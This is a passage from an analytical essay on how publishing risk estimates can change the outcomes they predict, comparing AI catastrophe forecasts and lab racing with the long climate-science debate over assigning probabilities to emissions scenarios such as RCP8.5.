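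Experiments could separate these causes. Biggs describes studies in which researchers picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared their results with those of other pupils at the end of the year. Researchers could likewise show an extinction estimate to a random half of a group of voters or officials, then compare what the two halves supported. Biggs thinks such experiments give a lower limit on the effect of a belief, because participants often suspect a trick. A further difficulty for AI is that people lose nothing by answering a survey, whereas a chief executive who stops a training run may lose the race.

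### Warnings that may encourage a race

A warning that AI could overpower humanity is also a claim that AI will be extremely powerful, and readers can act on either part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of extinction from AI, had done more than anyone else to speed up work towards human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, some of the best-known warnings about AI encouraged labs to develop it.

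One founder's recollection is not enough to show that the warnings were self-fulfilling. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Google was investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and cheaper computing would have attracted competitors anyway. The warnings may have affected who raced and how early more than whether anyone raced at all.

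Investors may also respond to the technology's power. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Critics say the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their value and to invite regulation that would favour them. Axios reporters who had spent months talking to the companies' staff found them increasingly frightened, which suggests that the fear is real, but sincere warnings can attract money just as well.

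The *missile gap* is an older case of estimates contributing to an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to help cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

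The forecast of a Soviet lead was already wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so it would have failed even if nobody had read it. That makes it a mistaken forecast rather than a self-defeating one. The warnings fit Merton's example of the two nations better. They helped to justify an American build-up, which gave Soviet leaders a much larger force to catch up with, and they did so over the following decade. This interpretation is uncertain, since both governments had other reasons to build missiles, including the rivalry between their own armed services and the Soviet retreat over Cuba in 1962.

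For AI, the comparison suggests that estimates of a rival's progress may be more dangerous to publish than estimates of the shared risk. An estimate of how close China is to overtaking American labs gives those labs a reason to speed up, while an estimate of the chance that any race ends in catastrophe gives both sides some reason to slow down. Reports often contain both, and their authors cannot choose which one a government will act on.

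### How much a modeller should allow for

Most published risk estimates probably don't change anyone's behaviour. Hinton's figure circulated for years without stopping any training runs, and few chief executives are likely to change their plans because of a number in a technical report. In the worked example, a change of 4 percentage points in the chance of racing alters the total risk by only 1 point, which is far less than the disagreement among the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises. For an obscure report, a modeller can reasonably ignore the effect of publication and spend the time on the estimate itself.

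This excuse is weakest for the most important models. If regulators compared an estimate with a fixed limit, as Touzet and colleagues propose, the estimate would be intended to change a lab's decisions. A rule that a lab must halt if the published risk is 10% or more would recreate the threshold example, in which no single figure is correct.

Modellers who want people to keep listening have a practical reason to be accurate, as well as an ethical one. An inaccurate warning can do more good at first. Suppose a modeller publishes 30%, the labs hold back and the true risk falls to 15%, whereas publishing 20% would have been accurate but left the risk at 20%. Many people who publish warnings would be glad to have published the 30%, on the view that a warning should be judged by the harm it prevents. But readers who see that nothing happened may conclude that the modeller exaggerated. If they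 take the next 30% only half as seriously, the true risk will be 22.5% instead of 15%.

Conditional estimates avoid much of this. The modeller can publish the two figures in the example, 30% if labs race and 5% if they do not, and leave out the chance of racing. Both figures stay correct however the labs respond, so the modeller does not need to predict that response. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". Because his warning is conditional, better alignment work would not prove it wrong. Hubinger's 10%, by contrast, combines the danger of the technology with a guess about what labs and governments will do, including what they will do after reading the estimate.

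To stay accurate after publication, a conditional risk estimate has to specify everything that readers might change in response. For example, if a report put the risk in a race between labs at 30%, frightened labs might still race but test their systems more carefully. The risk in a race might then fall to 25%, and the published figure would be wrong. Some clients, such as insurers, also need an estimate of the total risk, although they can keep it private. Some climate researchers call this effect of publication on risk reflexive uncertainty, and their field has argued at length about whether to attach probabilities to its conditional projections.

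Publishing a correct conditional estimate can also do harm. In the two-lab game, a tool that cut the danger of fast work from 30% to 28% was enough to make both labs race. A study would have the same effect if two Careful labs believed the danger was 30% and the study established that it had been 28% all along. The estimate would still be correct after the labs reacted, but publishing it would raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 28%. A government that commissioned the study would have to treat publication as a decision node of its own, and might want an agreement between the labs in place before it released the result.

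## The climate debate over probabilities for emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether to publish probabilities for future greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in 2100 will depend on the choices of governments, companies and households, some of whom read climate projections. Researchers have tried leaving probabilities out, publishing conditional ones, and putting a probability on government policy itself. Conditional probabilities have met the least resistance.

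### Forty scenarios without odds

Climate models need as input an *emissions scenario*, which describes a path of future greenhouse gas emissions. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 of them in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recounts that the report used six computer models and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios. The IPCC report recommends scenarios for systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood.

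The scenarios follow four storylines. A1 is a globalised world of very rapid economic growth, and B1 is an equally globalised world with more equality and cleaner technology. A2 and B2 are more regional. A1 comes in three versions, which rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), on other energy sources (A1T) or on a balance of the two (A1B). The concentration of CO2 in the air triples by 2100 in A1FI and doubles in A1T. None of the scenarios includes a new policy aimed at climate change.

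The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected almost at once, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006) makes the argument more fully. Risk is probability times consequence, so a politician who has to weigh climate change against housing or health research needs both. Some IPCC authors called the six main scenarios "equally sound", which left politicians to guess what the experts thought. Schneider gave the example of a ten-kilometre asteroid strike, which would be an unimaginable catastrophe but is nobody's main concern because the odds are about one in 100 million a year.

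Users supplied their own probabilities. According to *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), a well-known 2001 analysis treated a set of scenarios as equally likely. The probabilities that result from equal weighting depend on whether the user counts scenarios or storylines. The fossil-intensive A1FI scenario gets a probability of 17% if the user weights the six main scenarios equally, but 8% if the user weights the four storylines equally and divides A1's share equally among its three versions.

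Schneider also asked his lecture audiences whether the egalitarian B1 scenario was more probable than A1FI. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen thought so. A show of hands is a crude method, but it suggests that few people consider the scenarios equally likely when asked.

### Why the scenario builders refused

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the report, answered Schneider two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They urged researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that emissions, unlike physical quantities, depend on human choices. Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell replied in the same journal that probabilities would help people plan for climate change.

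Both sides accepted probabilities for the physical part of the problem. Schneider and Lempert's group both reproduced the same probability curve for *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the concentration of CO2 doubles. Its true value is unknown but does not depend on human decisions. The curve gives a 10% chance of 1.1°C or less, a 50% chance of 2°C or less, and a 10% chance of 6.8°C or more.

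The arguments against assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios vary in strength. One is that society may follow different rules in future, whereas physical laws stay the same, a contrast van Vuuren and Riahi draw in *Probabilistic scenario analysis*. This is a good reason to use a wide probability distribution, but someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief, as Kadane and Larkey did, can still assign one.

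The distributions that researchers produced do show how little the evidence constrains them. Dessai and van der Sluijs (2007), in *Uncertainty and Climate Change Adaptation*, describe two studies that drew thousands of values for inputs such as productivity growth and ran them through a model. Converted into billions of tonnes of CO2 a year, the figures for 2100 were:

| Study | Middle estimate | 95% range |
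| --- | --- | --- |
| Webster and colleagues, 2002 | 73 | 26 to 143 |
| Leggett and colleagues, 2003 | 52 | 37 to 73 |

The first study gives an even chance of emissions above 73 billion tonnes, while the second gives a chance of only a few per cent. A sea-wall engineer who picked either study would rely heavily on its authors' judgment about the inputs.

Another argument is that governments should not be given probabilities for their own decisions because, as Levi and Spohn pointed out, a decision-maker doesn't need them to choose. This argument is weaker against Schneider than it seems. The scenarios of 2000 left out new climate policy, so probabilities for them would already have been conditional on governments taking no further action. A small country also controls very little of the world's emissions and can treat the rest as uncertain.

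In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) added the argument from reflexive uncertainty, which arises because people may react to a forecast of emissions. For this reason, they considered every probability of future climate change provisional. They also considered human reactions "largely intractable" to predict.

Nobody knows how governments would respond to, say, a 20% rather than a 40% chance of high emissions, so a forecaster cannot allow for the reaction. The reaction may also be too small to matter, because world emissions depend on power stations and vehicles that last for years. Dessai and Hulme themselves concluded that it was still unclear whether probabilities help people adapt, and that the answer depends on who uses them and over what period.

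### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, of the research organisation RAND, proposed a way to make decisions without settling the dispute. Lempert and Nakicenovic, with two other colleagues, call the usual method "predict-then-act": experts agree on probabilities, and analysts then pick the policy with the best expected result. They considered this a poor fit for climate change, where people disagree about the models, the probabilities and the values at stake. *Robust decision making* starts from the policies instead:

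1. List the policies that the client could adopt.
2. Use a computer to generate a large set of plausible futures, each combining one guess about how the world works with one of the policies.
3. Look for a policy that does fairly well compared with the alternatives in most of the futures.
4. Find the futures in which that policy does badly.
5. Look for changes that would protect against those futures, and test the revised policy.
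6. Report how probable the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

An invented example shows the calculation. A coastal town can build a low sea wall, a high one, or a low one with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. The costs below, in millions of dollars, include flood damage.

| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
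| Low wall | 10 | 100 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 |
| Low wall that the town can raise | 16 | 46 |

If *p* is the probability of a large rise, the expected costs are 10 + 90*p* for the low wall, 40 for the high wall and 16 + 30*p* for the adaptable one. The adaptable wall is cheapest when *p* is between 10% and 80%, so councillors who put *p* at 20% and those who put it at 70% can vote for the same plan.

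Lempert and colleagues report a similar result for cutting emissions. They show how probable severe climate damage and large swings in climate would have to be before a government should switch from one adaptive strategy to another. The choice depended on those two probabilities and hardly at all on the study's other uncertainties.

Dessai applied the first part of the method to a water company in the east of England. The test covered changes in summer rainfall from a 25% increase to a 50% decrease, and errors of up to 50% either way in the model of rivers and reservoirs. The company's plan for the 2030s worked in most combinations but failed where climate change would require more than 25 million litres of extra water a day. A manager can then look for a cheap source of extra water without first deciding how likely the driest futures are.

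The method still requires judgment, as Lempert and colleagues admit, because somebody has to choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare. Assumptions about human choices can also re-enter the analysis unnoticed. The adaptable sea wall works only if a later council pays to raise it. If there is a 50% chance that the council would refuse, the wall's expected cost after a large rise goes up from 46 to 76. It is then cheapest only when *p* is between 20% and 40%, so the councillors at 20% and 70% would no longer agree.

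For the same reason, a robust analysis of AI policy would have to include different guesses about how labs respond to each policy. The two-lab example already gives the kind of result Lempert recommends, since the government only has to judge whether the labs would be more than 40% likely to race without the safety tool.

### Asking the experts

Ho and colleagues took up Schneider's challenge by surveying people who build or use emissions scenarios. They divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked the experts to judge, for each of the 15 pairs of ranges, how much more likely one was than the other. They then calculated a probability distribution from the answers. People asked for probabilities directly often give answers that add up to more than 100%, and this method avoids that problem.

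In the first of three studies, 38 experts estimated emissions under a "baseline" with mild climate policies at best. The median of their middle estimates was about 54 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. In the other two studies, experts gave separate estimates for the baseline and for a world with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments pledged to limit warming. The typical middle estimate among the ten experts in the second study was 71 billion tonnes for the baseline and 57 billion under the agreement. In the third, 16 of 18 experts expected lower emissions under the agreement.

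Hardly any of the experts treated the ranges as equally likely, which supports Schneider. But they disagreed widely, and three of the 66 gave middle estimates below zero for the baseline, meaning that people would remove more CO2 than they emitted. Some others refused to take part because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities at all, so the published distributions leave out some of the method's critics.

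The Paris question also did not fully separate policy from everything else. The experts were asked for a "realistic trajectory" given the current status of climate policies, so they still had to guess what governments would do over the following eight decades. A question about a fixed policy, such as a carbon tax of a stated size, would have left them less to guess.

Ho and colleagues compared the experts' estimates with those from six economic models whose builders had drawn population and economic growth from probability distributions. The typical middle estimate for the baseline was 87 billion tonnes from the models and 58 billion from the experts. The models' estimates may be too high or too widely spread because the models treated population and economic growth as independent, and the experts may have been repeating shared views. Nobody can check the estimates until 2100, and even then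 only if governments have kept to the baseline.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* judges existing scenarios by comparing five sets of simulated emissions, from four economic models, with the emissions that would produce each scenario's CO2 concentration. The highest-concentration scenario came out as unlikely after 2050, but the most likely scenario differed between models. Four models are a small sample, and they do not all cover the same sources of emissions.

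### A probability for climate policy itself

Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, went further and gave probabilities to government policy. Their paper, *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025), is mainly for investors, who cannot value an asset without some idea of how likely each future is.

Rebonato and colleagues begin with 5,905 published estimates of the *social cost of carbon*, the harm done by emitting one more tonne, which economists recommend as the level for a carbon tax. After they remove absurd values, including one that implied a tax bill far larger than the world economy, the average is about $157 per tonne of carbon in 2010 dollars. Governments charge much less. The researchers put the actual price at $50 to $70, allowing for the emissions that no carbon price covers. They shift the distribution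 of estimates down until its average matches that price, then convert each price in the distribution into a speed of cutting emissions.

Their alternative method ignores the economists. It uses the *maximum-entropy* distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond the actual carbon price and an upper limit on what societies would pay. Either way, the last step is a weighted average:

P(warming above 3°C) = sum over policies of P(policy) × P(warming above 3°C | policy)

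*Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026) gives a middle estimate of 2.8 to 2.9°C of warming by 2100, with a roughly 35% to 40% chance of exceeding 3°C and a very low chance of staying within 1.5°C.

Rebonato and colleagues find it reassuring that the two methods agree, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods start from the same average carbon price. The maximum-entropy distribution falls off exponentially, so raising that average from $50 to $70 increases the chance that governments adopt a price above the economists' $157 from about 4% (e^(−157/50)) to about 11%.

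The method also assumes that the gap between what economists advise and what politicians do will persist, since it has lasted for decades. Lucas's objection applies, because a run of disasters or a cheap substitute for oil could change the gap. The assumption may still be the best available guide for an investor who cannot influence policy. But a finance minister setting a carbon tax should use only the second factor in the formula, the chance of high warming given each policy.

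Rebonato and colleagues regard the temperatures they predict as too dangerous and urge governments to close the gap. If governments took this advice, the probabilities would turn out to be wrong, so an investor who uses them is in effect assuming that the article will not persuade governments.

### The highest scenario and its retirement

The dispute over the RCP8.5 emissions scenario shows what can happen when researchers publish a scenario without a probability. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. Van Vuuren and Riahi place the scenario at the high end of more than 500 published scenarios and describe its world as one of 12 billion people that turns back to coal. Many studies nevertheless used it, or its successor SSP5-8.5, as their picture of a future without new climate policy, and readers took it for a forecast. Pielke (2026),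 a long-standing critic, says in *Fool Us Once* that this misuse began early and grew because nobody corrected it.

In April 2026, the researchers who design scenarios for the newest round of climate models dropped SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the replacements in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. President Trump posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). A GB News headline, *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*, also presents the change as an admission.

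RCP8.5 describes what would happen under certain conditions. Calling it wrong because those conditions did not arise treats it as a forecast, and so does claiming that climate action has saved the world from it. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new medium scenario with the average of the scenarios that assumed no new policy, which reached about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. By that comparison, policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C. Comparing with RCP8.5 would give a cut of 1.7°C, but about 1°C of that comes from choosing an extreme starting point.

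A label such as "unlikely" would probably have helped prevent the confusion, since it is hard to describe an unlikely future as business as usual. An exact probability would have been harder to defend, because the IPCC would have had to choose between expert judgment and economic models. Only three of the 66 experts surveyed by Ho and colleagues gave a baseline estimate within the range of the high-fossil storyline behind SSP5-8.5, but the economic models put much more weight on high emissions.

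The new set has seven scenarios, according to *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*. They still have no numerical probabilities, but van Vuuren and colleagues link them more closely to policy. The high end represents a failure of climate policy, the medium levels follow current policy, and the low levels match international agreements. Calling the old high scenario implausible is a judgment about its likelihood, even without a number.

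IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' consortium, notes that the highest scenario is lower than before and that the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the high scenario if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Dropping an implausible emissions path therefore does not rule out the temperatures associated with it.

The new labels have not ended the argument. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) questions the new high scenario as well. In September 2026 Pielke also objected to a *New York Times* article, co-written by Hausfather, for calling the new scenarios "forecasts". If a specialist can use that word in a newspaper, other readers will probably read the scenarios as forecasts too. The next IPCC report, which will use the scenarios, is not due until 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht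 University's *New global emission scenarios*, so there is plenty of time for that reading to spread.

### Where the two sides came closer

The IPCC (2007) still described two camps. One wanted experts to supply probabilities before decision-makers invented their own, and the other thought such probabilities would misrepresent how little anyone knew. By then some researchers were already combining the two approaches, keeping storylines for the large social choices and using probabilities for what might happen within each storyline.

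O'Neill's *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* assigns probabilities to population outcomes within a given storyline. Dessai and van der Sluijs report that the original scenarios for the A2 storyline ranged from 103 to 121 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, whereas O'Neill's 95% range was 51 to 117 billion. The original scenarios had made emissions look much more certain than they were, even for readers who accepted all the storyline's social assumptions.

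Detlef van Vuuren, who later led the work on the new scenarios, used the same approach with an energy model, varying 26 inputs within each storyline. Van Vuuren and Riahi doubt that anyone can assign a probability to the emergence of strict climate policy, but they think it is "much easier" to assign probabilities to results that are conditional on such a policy. Dessai and Hulme, who had stressed reflexive uncertainty, also saw considerable scope for combining conditional probabilities with scenarios.

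This compromise did not fully settle the debate. Some experts would not answer even the conditional questions that Ho and colleagues asked, and investors still want a single distribution. The compromise also leaves out how long governments will delay action, which may be the largest uncertainty. In a study that van Vuuren and Riahi summarise, political delay affected the chance of limiting warming to 2°C more than the climate's physical response, energy demand or technology did. A government can use conditional results to see the effects of delay, but a town building a sea wall still has to judge how long the delay will last.

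### How the AI case differs

Climate models can use physics to estimate the warming from a given path of emissions, and researchers can test those models against past temperatures. AI modellers have no comparable basis for a conditional estimate such as "30% if labs race". Conditional estimates would show AI modellers whether they disagree about the technology or about people's behaviour, but would probably remove less of the disagreement than they did for climate.

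AI development also has far fewer actors than carbon emissions do. Suppose 1,000 equal emitters each have an independent 50% chance of halving their emissions. The total will almost certainly fall by between 23% and 27%. If three labs each have an independent 50% chance of pausing, there is a 25% chance that either all of them pause or none do. Real emissions are less predictable than in this example, because emitters influence one another and a few large countries dominate the total. Even so, a trend is a better guide to the behaviour of millions of households and firms than to that of three companies.

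Because there are few actors in AI, the client is more likely to be one of them. The American government has authority over several of the leading AI labs, whereas no single government controls most of the world's emissions. If the client is the American government, an overall probability of catastrophe would therefore obscure more of what it can change than an overall probability of high emissions would for most governments.

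AI modellers also have less to measure than climate modellers. Rebonato and colleagues could use carbon prices as evidence of how much governments will pay to avoid climate damage. AI safety has no market price, and a lab's spending on it is partly private and hard to separate from ordinary product work. To copy the climate method, a modeller would have to estimate the gap between recommended and actual caution from a few years of safety policies, which the labs have already rewritten.

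RCP8.5 lasted about 15 years before researchers retired it, while Anthropic's original commitment to pause lasted 29 months. An AI scenario "anchored to current policy" could therefore be out of date before an expert panel finished reviewing it. The shorter timescale also has an advantage, because forecasts about labs and governments can be checked within months. A modeller who gives a 30% probability to a new safety law within a year will soon know whether it passed. After enough such forecasts, the modeller can check how often events given 30% occurred, which climate researchers cannot do for emissions in 2100.
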